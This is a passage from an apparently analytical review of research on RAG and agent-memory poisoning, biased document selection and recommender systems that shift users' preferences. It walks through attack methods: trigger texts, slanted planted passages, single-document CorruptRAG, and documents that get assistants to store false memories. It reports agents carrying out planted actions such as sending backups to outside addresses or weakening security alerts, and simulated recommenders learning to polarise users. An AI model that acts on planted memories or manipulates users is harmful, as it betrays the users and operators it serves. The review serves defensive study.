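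Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, compared selection rules more directly. They added true but one-sided documents to a collection until these made up, on average, 18.9% of the debate documents on each topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents prepared for the study and judged that sources supported the claims in all of them. The researchers then kept the collection and the 210 questions the same and changed how they chose the five documents that Claude Opus 4.8 read. They scored each answer +1 if it was in favour, −1 if against and 0 if neutral. The table gives the average scores.

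| How the five documents were chosen | Collection with added "for" documents | Collection with added "against" documents |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| At random from the 20 most relevant | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Relevant but different from each other | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |

Adding the documents was a form of planting, but the differences between rows come from selection. In the "against" collection, replacing the most relevant documents with a balanced set moved the average by 0.363, almost a fifth of the scale. The balanced rule could search further down the ranking to fill its quotas, so the rules didn't choose from exactly the same pool. The rule that favoured variety passed on slightly fewer of the added documents than the balanced rule, yet the answers under it leaned further against. The mix of opinions across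 all five documents therefore affected the answers more than the number of planted documents did.

Warning the model helped less than balancing the documents. When the researchers kept the most relevant documents but told the model that they might be lopsided, the scores moved only to +0.256 and −0.291, since the warning couldn't supply the missing arguments. Combining balanced documents with the warning brought the scores to +0.024 and +0.019.

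Even a model that recognises unreliable evidence may not discount it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources with different track records, then swapped the track records and measured how often each model's choice changed with them. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. The effect was only 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, which always identified the more reliable source, and 100 points for GPT-6 Sol. Telling two of the smaller models how to weigh sources increased the effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points, so telling an agent about a ranker's bias might help if the agent is also told how to correct for it.

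Some models also respond to information that the prompt shows to be worthless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option questions along with a prediction from a source that the prompt described as correct 25% of the time, no better than chance. Both shifted substantially towards the predicted answer. They did so even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%, which should have led them to rule that answer out.

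A model given both sides may still not use them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the items for and against claims on which the evidence conflicted, then judged the claims. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict, its own list contained opposing evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33.

In all of these tests, the selected text serves as evidence about a question. Selected episodes might also lead an agent to adopt a persona, even if the agent knows the selection rule.

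### Reordering documents and altering them

The best-known attacks on the opinions expressed in RAG answers change the documents as well as their ranking, though researchers often describe them as ranking manipulation. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can't see or change the retriever. The attacker first gets the system to repeat the passages it has retrieved, then trains a substitute to imitate the retriever, using those passages as positive examples and less relevant documents as negative ones. The attacker uses the substitute to help generate short trigger texts and adds them to documents that already support the desired opinion. These documents then rise in the ranking and crowd out the others.

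Across four subject areas, the attack shifted the opinion in the answers by an average of 50% in the intended direction, and shifted the views of people who read them by 20%. This suggests that control over ranking could have a large effect, since the documents already contained those opinions. But the model also saw the trigger text, so some of the effect may have come from that text rather than from the ranking. An operator wouldn't need trigger text, because it can set the ranking rule directly.

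*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends this kind of attack to many related questions on one topic. It rewrites the documents more extensively, changing words and sentences to alter the opinion before adding a trigger, so it is weaker evidence about what selection alone can do.

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, leave existing documents alone and add new ones. Their attacker has a language model write eight passages with different views on a question. A separate model turns each passage d into an embedding E(d), and a standard statistical method finds the direction u along which the eight differ most. Since the topic is the same throughout, this direction mainly reflects which side a passage takes, and its score is

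PS(d) = u · E(d)

The attacker picks the passage with the most extreme score, generates ten more like it, and publishes them where the system will collect them.

Other work changes only the selection or order of existing documents. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varies the bias at each position in the list of retrieved documents. For each model and number of documents, it fits a linear equation that predicts the bias of the answer, then picks the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias below a limit. An operator could use the same equation to aim for a particular bias. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tested every possible order of the relevant documents for a question and found large differences in the accuracy of models' answers, but it did not measure opinion.

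| Source | What changed | Added or altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Shmatikov | Mix of genuine arguments | None |
| *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Choice and order of documents | None |
| *Rank4Gen* | Choice and order of documents | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Contents of the collection, then the selection rule | True documents added before the rules were compared |
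| Wu and Saxena | Contents of the collection | Slanted passages added |
| Chen and colleagues | Ranking of existing documents | Triggers added |
| *Topic-FlipRAG* | Opinions and ranking of documents | Documents rewritten and triggers added |

### A missing safety record

A selector can do the most damage by leaving out one decisive record. In the ten-record example, the three favourable records gave odds of 8 to 1. Suppose the store also held a record of a failed inspection that cut the odds by a factor of 100. An agent that read all four records would put the probability of safety at about 7%. If the ranker left out the failed inspection, the agent would put it at 89%, and a filter that checked the displayed records for falsehoods, hidden commands or dangerous content would find nothing wrong.

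Fact-checking may even favour a slanted selection. Wu and Saxena ran their passages through an automatic fact-checker, which couldn't settle about 70% of the sentences in either slanted or ordinary passages. Of the rest, it supported 73% to 79% in slanted passages and 63% in ordinary ones. The slant carried over into the models' answers even when the prompt told them to evaluate the passages critically.

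An agent might still notice that something is missing, but models can treat a gap as a sign that nothing is wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether four models could spot answers citing internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The models saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. In some tests they also saw a line from a register of replacements, after the researchers had deleted half its entries. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught.

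| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

In this version, the line falsely described the old standard as in force. But the models also caught fewer errors when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. This is the opposite of how the sceptical buyers in Grossman and Milgrom's argument respond. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement wasn't statistically significant. Gemma regained at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. Where catches recovered, the models also began again to raise false alarms about standards that were still valid.

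The purchasing agent would be in a worse position than these models, which had the newer document. A warning might prompt the agent to search again or ask for the certificate, but it couldn't reveal the failed inspection.

An auditor with access to the whole store could add the missing record to the context and run a ranking intervention. Finding omissions wouldn't be enough, since an agent with 1,000 records and five slots leaves out 995 every time. Even if adding the record greatly changed the agent's choice, the auditor wouldn't know whether it should have. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built misleading social media posts from true fragments. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had been the first victim.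 Removing the most influential post weakened belief in such claims more than removing a random one. But valid evidence produced similar patterns in artificial cases where the researchers knew the truth. The auditor would therefore also have to judge what the failed inspection proved, for example whether it concerned the part the agent was about to buy.

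## Planted documents and memories

An outsider who can't change the purchasing agent's ranking rule may still be able to add something for the rule to rank, such as an email or a product page. Poisoning means planting a document or record so that it changes what the model does when a later search retrieves it. Researchers first studied poisoning in RAG, where the attacker only has to get a text into the collection. Agent memory adds a step, because the agent or its memory software must first write the record.

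### Two conditions for a planted text

A planted text has to reach the model, and it has to change the output once the model reads it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat these as separate conditions, so that

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(output changes | retrieved)

With five slots, the planted text only has to rank above the fifth-best genuine text. If the collection holds a single good match for the request, the planted text can easily take one of the other four slots, and the context will then contain only one genuine text that is a good match. A shortage of genuine material therefore helps the attacker meet both conditions.

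A planted text has to be retrieved and then persuade the model, and these two conditions can conflict. Retrievers rank texts higher when they resemble the request, so a text that only repeated the request would rank near the top but wouldn't change the model's answer. A persuasive case for a false answer has to include material that the request doesn't mention, which can lower its rank. Suppose one version of a text is retrieved 95% of the time and then changes the model's answer 30% of the time, while a more persuasive version has rates of 70% and 80%. The first succeeds in 28.5% of cases and the second in 56%, so the second is more dangerous even though it is retrieved less often.

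A planted document written both to be retrieved and to sway the model may look odd. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it must also be natural enough to pass for ordinary content. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter based on the premise that one document can rarely do all three. The paper's own tests weaken this premise somewhat, because planted texts that paraphrased the request instead of repeating it kept almost the same retrieval rank and got past the part of the filter that looked for repetition.

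### From five planted texts to one

The best-known early attack on RAG is *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues first posted in 2024. They planted five texts for each targeted question. According to Munir and colleagues, this made the system give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

The attack worked largely because the planted texts outnumbered the accurate ones. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. For most of them, fewer than three of the five texts that a system retrieved without any planted texts were relevant. Five planted texts could easily form a majority or even fill all five slots, leaving no room for the kind of opposing text that could change a model's position in Triedman and Shmatikov's tests.

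Munir and colleagues later tested the same attack and measured lower success rates of 67%, 87% and 64% on three sets of questions, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50 slots. Differences in the language model probably explain part of the gap, since the model used in the original tests is no longer available.

Planting five texts for every question takes more work than planting one, and it gives a defender more to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed an attack, CorruptRAG, that plants only one. Language models tend to favor information that looks more recent, and the planted text exploits this to discredit the genuine texts retrieved with it. It can succeed even when outnumbered, provided the retriever selects it. The simpler version of CorruptRAG affects little beyond the exact question it targets. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as more general false knowledge,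 which can also affect related questions.

### When genuine text is plentiful

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, May 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Some attacks aimed for a particular false answer, and others tried to make the system refuse to answer. The researchers ran each attack on 100 questions from each of five standard collections, then repeated the tests on medium and large versions of every collection, expanded with more texts containing the correct answers. The system retrieved five texts per question and passed them to GPT-4o-mini.

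The table gives success rates on Natural Questions, in percent. The last attack, AgentPoison, was meant to make the system refuse any question that contained a trigger phrase.

| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 64 | 15 | 5 |
| CorruptRAG, simpler version | 89 | 14 | 0 |
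| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| AgentPoison | 99 | 5 | 3 |

For most questions, only one of the five texts retrieved from the original collection contained the correct answer. Searches of the expanded collections returned more texts with the correct answer, and these were also closer to the question, so they pushed planted texts out of the context and contradicted those that remained.

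The benchmark also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the planted texts got into the context, which helps to separate the two conditions. On the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever scored 0.48 and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG scored 0.40. The retriever selected both attacks' texts about equally well, yet the second attack succeeded more than four times as often. Its advantage must have come from how its texts affected the model once they were in the context. Several of the researchers who ran the benchmark had also designed CorruptRAG, so an independent comparison would be useful.

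Showing the model more texts made little difference to attack success. On the original collection, most attacks worked well however many texts the model saw, because the extra texts were mainly irrelevant. On the expansions, the extra texts included more planted ones but also more correct ones, and success generally didn't rise. CorruptRAG was again an exception on the medium expansion, where it improved with more texts.

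These results don't mean that a large store is safe. The expansions added correct answers to the questions under attack, not just more text. A purchasing agent may have 10,000 records but only one about a given supplier's safety certificate. For a request about that supplier, its store is much more like the original collections, where the attacks worked well.

The same caveat applies to the newer single-document results. Lu and colleagues planted one document per question, which presented the false answer as the result of a recent change in the facts. On four small language models, the attack succeeded in 86% to 91% of cases on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO, which is based on web searches. It matched or beat the best of four earlier methods in every test, by up to 11 percentage points. However, the tests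 used only a small part of each collection: 115 to 127 of 2.7 million genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 of 5.2 million for HotpotQA, and 9,139 of 8.8 million for MS MARCO. The attack succeeded least often on MS MARCO, where the planted documents competed with the most genuine passages, although the collections also differ in other ways.

The attacks in the benchmark were less effective when a system rewrote each question using the earlier conversation. The planted texts matched the original wording, so rewriting made retrieval harder to predict. But adapted versions of the same attacks often succeeded against agents that retrieved records of past tasks as examples. Those agents also searched by similarity to the request, so the attacks needed few changes.

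### Writing, retrieval and use

An attack on agent memory succeeds only if the system writes the planted record, a later request retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured each of these stages in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). In their scenario, a user asks an assistant about a document that an attacker controls, and text in the document leads the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The attacker can't see the memory store and takes no part in later conversations.

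The researchers used an automated search to find one reusable form of the attack, then combined it with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a planted goal. Of these, 500 had "behaviour" goals, which concerned what the assistant says, such as favouring a brand, taking a political position or believing something false about the user's health or finances. The other 200 had "agent action" goals, which concerned what an agent does, such as sending backups to an outside address or weakening a security alert.

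The table shows, as percentages, how often each model saved the planted memory with its own memory tool and how often a planted memory, once in the context, affected the outcome of a related later request.

| Model | Saved, behaviour | Saved, action | Used, behaviour | Used, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
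| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

A model that is better at rejecting false memories when saving them may be worse at ignoring them when replying. GPT-5.4 saved almost every false memory about behaviour, but fewer than half of them affected its replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer, but those that reached its context affected the reply 69% of the time.

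The setting around the model also affects what gets saved. In some products, a separate program decides what to remember after each exchange. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this setup with a program that saw the user's question and the model's answer but not the document, so the false claim could be saved only if the model repeated it in its answer. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the program saved 75.0% of behaviour goals and 46.5% of action goals. The results also depended heavily on which language model ran the memory program. Across all six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the planted memory in 24.3% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the main experiment used, saved it in 63.8%.

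The high storage rates come from an attack refined for that purpose. A simpler one, which put the planted goal in a fake user review, got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save behaviour goals less than 5% of the time. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked 62% to 79% of the time on the other three models. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks by hand in companies' own chat interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These results show that the problem exists in real products, but not how common it is, because all 25 attacks had already succeeded once.

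Retrieval was the easiest stage for the attacker when the later request was on a related topic. In the main tests, a separate language model selected the relevant memories, and it picked the planted one 90% to 98% of the time. According to the paper's abstract and results table, the 60% to 89% range in the last column of the table above is the rate at which agents carried out the attacker's intended action after the memory had reached them. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes it as the rate at which agents retrieved the planted memories.

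A planted behaviour goal counts as "used" whether the reply mentions it in passing or is built around it. A language model therefore graded how much the goal influenced each reply on a four-point scale. Across related and unrelated requests combined, GPT-5.4's replies showed at least some influence in 21% of cases and strong influence in 16%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 45.5% and 38%, so most of the influence was strong.

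### Why the stage rates can't be multiplied

It is tempting to estimate the overall risk by multiplying the three rates. But the correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues mostly measured the stages separately. For the retrieval and use tests, they first asked each model directly to save the planted goals. When a model refused, they used the wording a more compliant model had saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to save 43.5% of the action goals, so its 60% usage rate was measured on many memories it had refused to save. The storage tests also covered 700 goals, while the later tests covered 400, half of which had a related request.

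The researchers therefore also followed the same cases through all three stages for five of the models. The table compares these results for related requests with the product of the separate rates.

| Model | Behaviour, product | Behaviour, measured | Action, product | Action, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 41 | 79 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 58 | 69 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 52 | 4 | 3 |
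| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 | 74 | 57 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67 | 69 | 63 | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest gap for behaviour goals. It saved 72 of 100 planted goals, the retriever selected 63 of those, and 52 of those affected the reply. The usage rate among retrieved memories was therefore 82.5%, compared with 69% in the separate test. The stages may well be linked, since a false memory that seems plausible enough to save may also seem plausible enough to act on. With samples this small, chance could also explain part of the difference. For GPT-5.4's action goals, the product is too high mainly because the model saved 81% of the goals in this test rather than 97%.

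### Close and distant requests

The end-to-end rates for behaviour goals ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% when the later request was related to the planted goal, and from 0% to 1% when it wasn't. For action goals, the rates ranged from 3% to 66% for related requests and from 0% to 5% for unrelated ones. A false memory that the purchasing agent's user trusts a certain valve maker would matter when the agent buys valves, but hardly ever when it books a meeting room.

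A planted memory may have no effect on an unrelated request because the retriever leaves it out or because the model reads it and ignores it. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the agents with every stored memory in the context, so that the planted one was always included. Behaviour goals still succeeded on only 0% to 5% of unrelated requests, so the models were mostly ignoring the memory. Selection made a clearer difference for action goals. GPT-5.5 carried out the planted action on 11% of unrelated requests with all memories in the context and on 2% when a separate model had selected the relevant ones. On related requests, the rates were 62% and 65% respectively.

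This comparison comes close to testing how a change in ranking affects an agent's conduct. Its result suggests that better ranking alone will not stop poisoning. A good ranker removes planted memories when they are irrelevant to a request, but it selects them for related requests because they are relevant, just as it would select true memories.

The researchers suggest that a planted memory works best when it passes for useful background, such as a preference, a constraint or a usual way of working. The model can then act on it while appearing to do exactly what the user asked. This also explains why agents that didn't act on the planted goal usually ignored it without comment. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which openly refused in 49 of the 134 cases where it didn't use the memory. When an agent ignored the planted goal, the record stayed in the store, where a later request could retrieve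 it.

Because of that persistence, the rate per request understates the risk. Suppose an agent has saved a planted memory that has a 5% chance of affecting each unrelated request. Over 50 requests, the chance that it affects at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that the requests are independent, which they probably aren't, since some memories have almost no bearing on anything outside their own topic.

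The tool-drift experiments by Dabas and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since private habits affected unrelated work. But they had selected scenarios for strong effects, while Pulipaka and colleagues paired action goals with unrelated tasks at random. A memory may affect unrelated tasks less on average, but still have a strong effect when a task happens to offer a setting that matches it.

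### How the retrieval design changes exposure

Pulipaka and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting memories, a language model and an embedding search. For the embedding search, they enlarged each store to between 40 and 60 memories and retrieved either 15 or five. The table shows how often each method retrieved the planted memory, in percent.

| Method | Behaviour, related | Behaviour, unrelated | Action, related | Action, unrelated |
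|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model selects | 90–95 | 3–8 | 94–98 | 13–18 |
| 15 closest by embedding | 97–99 | 34–44 | 100 | 99 |
| 5 closest by embedding | 90–92 | 3–6 | 100 | 98–99 |

An embedding search that always returns 15 records will do so even when few are relevant. Choosing 15 of 40 to 60 records at random would include the planted one 25% to 38% of the time, so the 34% to 44% for behaviour goals is not far above chance. Returning only five records removed most of this exposure for behaviour goals but did not reduce it for action goals, perhaps because the other memories in the store were about users' personal lives. If so, the planted memory about uploading files would be the closest match to almost any work task, even a different one.

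The paper estimates that GPT-5.4 would carry out planted actions on 21.6% of unrelated requests if it used embedding search. This is probably too high, because the estimate uses the usage rate for memories that a language model had judged relevant, and embedding search also returns ones not judged relevant. When GPT-5.4 had every memory in its context, including the planted one, the measured rate was 11%.

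Combining search methods can also increase exposure to planted records. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied an agent that did data analysis with GPT-4o and reused records of past successes. It retrieved the three best matches by keyword and the three best by embedding, so a planted record only had to rank highly in one of the two searches. The store held 100 ordinary records and 10 planted ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data. Over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records retrieved (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the store.

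The researchers attribute much of this to the combined search, but they didn't report how either method did alone. They wrote the 12 requests themselves, and the planted records covered the same kinds of task, so a broader set of requests might have retrieved fewer of those records. The attack would also require the agent to run code it found in a document, which few careful operators would allow. Most importantly for an agent's apparent values, the researchers counted what the agent retrieved but didn't measure what it did afterwards.

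In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also measured behaviour. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 cases in which an agent meets planted text during a task and then receives a related request in a new session. They tested two agent systems, Hermes and OpenClaw, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

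| | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text saved | 66.7% | 34.3% |
| Later behaviour affected, if saved | 64.7% | 17.4% |

Dash and colleagues calculated the second row only from cases in which the agent had saved the text, so the rates for the two stages can be multiplied within each type of attack. Averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Planted records have few chances to influence an agent that seldom reads its memory, though such an agent presumably also benefits less from true records.

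Retrieval probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Hermes also saves more readily, the two systems have different instructions, and a model may give more weight to text in its system prompt than to a search result. A fair test would keep one system's saved records and change only whether the software loads them automatically or in response to a search.

Hermes and OpenClaw differed most in how often they saved planted text that contained no command and simply stated a false fact that looked worth remembering. Hermes saved it in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. Such text is also hard to filter because it looks like ordinary information.

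### Companies that ask to be remembered

Companies can use poisoning to market themselves to a buyer's AI assistant instead of to the buyer. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender Security Research Team reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources.

Microsoft counted attempts, which could have had an effect only if an assistant saved the claim, retrieved it for a later request and gave it weight. The first step, saving the claim, seems uncertain. The fake-review attack that Pulipaka and colleagues used as a baseline had a success rate on behaviour goals of 0% to 79%, depending on the model. A company using a crude prompt might therefore influence users of one assistant but not users of another.

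Commercial goals were among the easiest planted goals for Pulipaka and colleagues to get models to save, probably because people really do have favourite brands. Once in the context, memories that promoted a product affected 41.5% of replies, averaged over the six models and over related and unrelated requests. This was the highest rate of any type of behaviour goal. If an assistant did save the claim "This company is a trusted source", it would be relevant to far more requests than a preference for one product. For the purchasing agent, it could affect every order in the company's line of business.

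### Mostly facts and actions

Very little of this research measures a change in what an agent values. The attacks on RAG mainly try to make a system give a false answer or refuse to answer. A system that names the wrong actor in a film has acquired a false belief, but this doesn't mean its priorities have changed.

The behaviour goals in *Hidden in Memory* look more like values, since 196 of the 500 were political or ideological and 211 promoted or attacked products. But the planted memories mostly describe the user. An assistant that recommends a brand because it believes the user prefers it is still trying to please the user. If it switches as soon as the user states a different preference, the memory changed only its belief. Memories that invented a fact about the user, such as a health condition, affected 40.0% of replies, almost as many as product promotion did. Memories that attributed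 a political or social belief to the user affected 28.0%.

Most action goals are closer to instructions, such as to send a file somewhere or alter a threshold. They are usually phrased as a standing wish of the user. They can do serious damage, and agents acted on planted goals about leaking private data more often than on any other kind. But an agent that uploads a file because it thinks the user requires it may still care about privacy as much as before in the rest of its work.

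Planted behaviour goals affected at most 5% of unrelated conversations, even when every memory was in the context. This steep drop on unrelated requests is also evidence against a change in priorities or persona, which should show in many tasks. The evidence is incomplete because the graders looked for the planted goal itself and might have missed a more general shift in tone or priorities.

False records of past work come closest to changing priorities, because they describe how the agent supposedly behaved and how well it turned out. In tests by Dash and colleagues, Hermes saved 73.3% of these false precedents, and 35.5% of those affected a later task. For OpenClaw, the figures were 31.7% and 11.7%. The shortcuts in *MemoryGraft* are also false precedents. Neither study tested whether an agent that had copied a false precedent would make the same trade-off in a different kind of task.

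An attacker would probably need more than one such record to change an agent's character. Each request in the *MemoryGraft* experiment retrieved an average of four records, about two of which were planted. With the invented values from the persona equation, two consistent records would bring the purchasing agent to its crossover point only if it already had about an 11% chance of putting price first. An agent with the 0.2% chance in the original example would need 16 planted records in its context at once. That many planted records would be harder to hide, but the agent might add to them itself, since many systems save a new record whenever a task appears to succeed.

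## What recommender systems show about ranking and preferences

A ranker can steer its reader even if no attacker or operator intends it to. A ranker trained to raise a score over many rounds may learn to do so by changing the reader. Most research on this concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products people see. Companies usually train these systems to increase engagement, such as clicks, likes or viewing time. An agent reading its memories is like a person reading a feed in some ways, but the differences between them determine which findings apply to the agent.

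### How a feed can gain by changing its readers

Some preferences produce more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons: a platform may have more content that suits them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender trained only on the next click is not rewarded for changing a user's tastes. One trained on total clicks over several weeks can also raise its score by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Companies increasingly train recommenders for long-term engagement by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which bring the most reward over time.

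A hypothetical feed illustrates the difference. It shows one post today and one tomorrow, each either calm or angry. The user starts with a 50% chance of clicking on a calm post and a 40% chance for an angry one. Seeing an angry post today raises the chance of clicking on an angry post tomorrow to 70% and changes nothing else.

| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with the original tastes |
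|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Calm | Angry | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Angry | Calm | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Angry | Angry | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 0.8 |

A short-sighted ranker compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a calm post on both days. A far-sighted one shows two angry posts, losing 0.1 clicks today to gain 0.2 tomorrow. If a click tomorrow is worth a fraction γ of a click today, the angry posts win when

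0.4 + 0.7γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which means when γ is above 0.5. Nobody has told the ranker to make the user angrier, and it doesn't need to represent anger at all. Yet by the user's original tastes, the sequence it chooses is the worst of the four.

A longer horizon can justify a larger initial loss. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system initially loses 100 points for showing him one, but once he has become a believer, it gains 100 for each further one. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system scores highest by showing him conspiracy theories every time.

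### When short-sighted training isn't enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that training a recommender only on immediate results can fail to stop it from learning to change its users. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a learner's inputs that its own outputs cause, such as a change in a feed's users. The paper calls an incentive to cause a shift "present" if doing so would improve the learner's score, and "hidden" if the learner wouldn't discover this however long it trained. Short-sighted training can hide the incentive without removing it, and a change in the training method may reveal it.

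In a test of this, a learner chose repeatedly between two actions, "defect" and "cooperate". Its reward depended on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that considers only its immediate reward should defect, which is the desired behaviour in this test. Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although each one still trained only on its immediate reward. The copying step favoured learners that were benefiting from their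 own earlier cooperation.

A company could add a similar selection step without realising it, for example by training several rankers on the next click and then keeping the one with the best results for the quarter.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

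The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A test for learned tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes between a system that could learn to manipulate its users and one that has. Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can affect users' interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Showing exploitation therefore requires comparing two training runs, and evidence that users changed isn't enough.

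They demonstrated the idea with a simulated feed that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, a rule loosely based on studies of polarisation on social media.

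With left-wing users, the trained recommender mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter of the session, apparently to infer their tastes. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's tastes couldn't be shifted this way, and the recommender showed that user centrist posts.

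A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Yet repeated training runs all produced the tampering strategy. Training can therefore produce manipulation even when a harmless strategy would do about as well. But the researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulation and used only five types of user in training, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen on a real platform.

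### Predicting and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict users' preferences under a new recommender. They compared these predictions with users' initial preferences and with the "natural" preferences users would develop if the recommendations were random.

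To penalise unwanted shifts, they scored each chosen item three times. If x is the item and u a set of preferences, both written as lists of numbers, the engagement is x · u, and the recommender maximises the total of

x · u(current) + x · u(initial) + x · u(natural)

A recommender gains less from changing its users under this rule, because the other two terms don't reward the change. In the invented feed, adding only the score based on original tastes gives two angry posts a total of 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 and two calm posts 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, so even a far-sighted ranker would choose the calm ones.

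The table shows the results for simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

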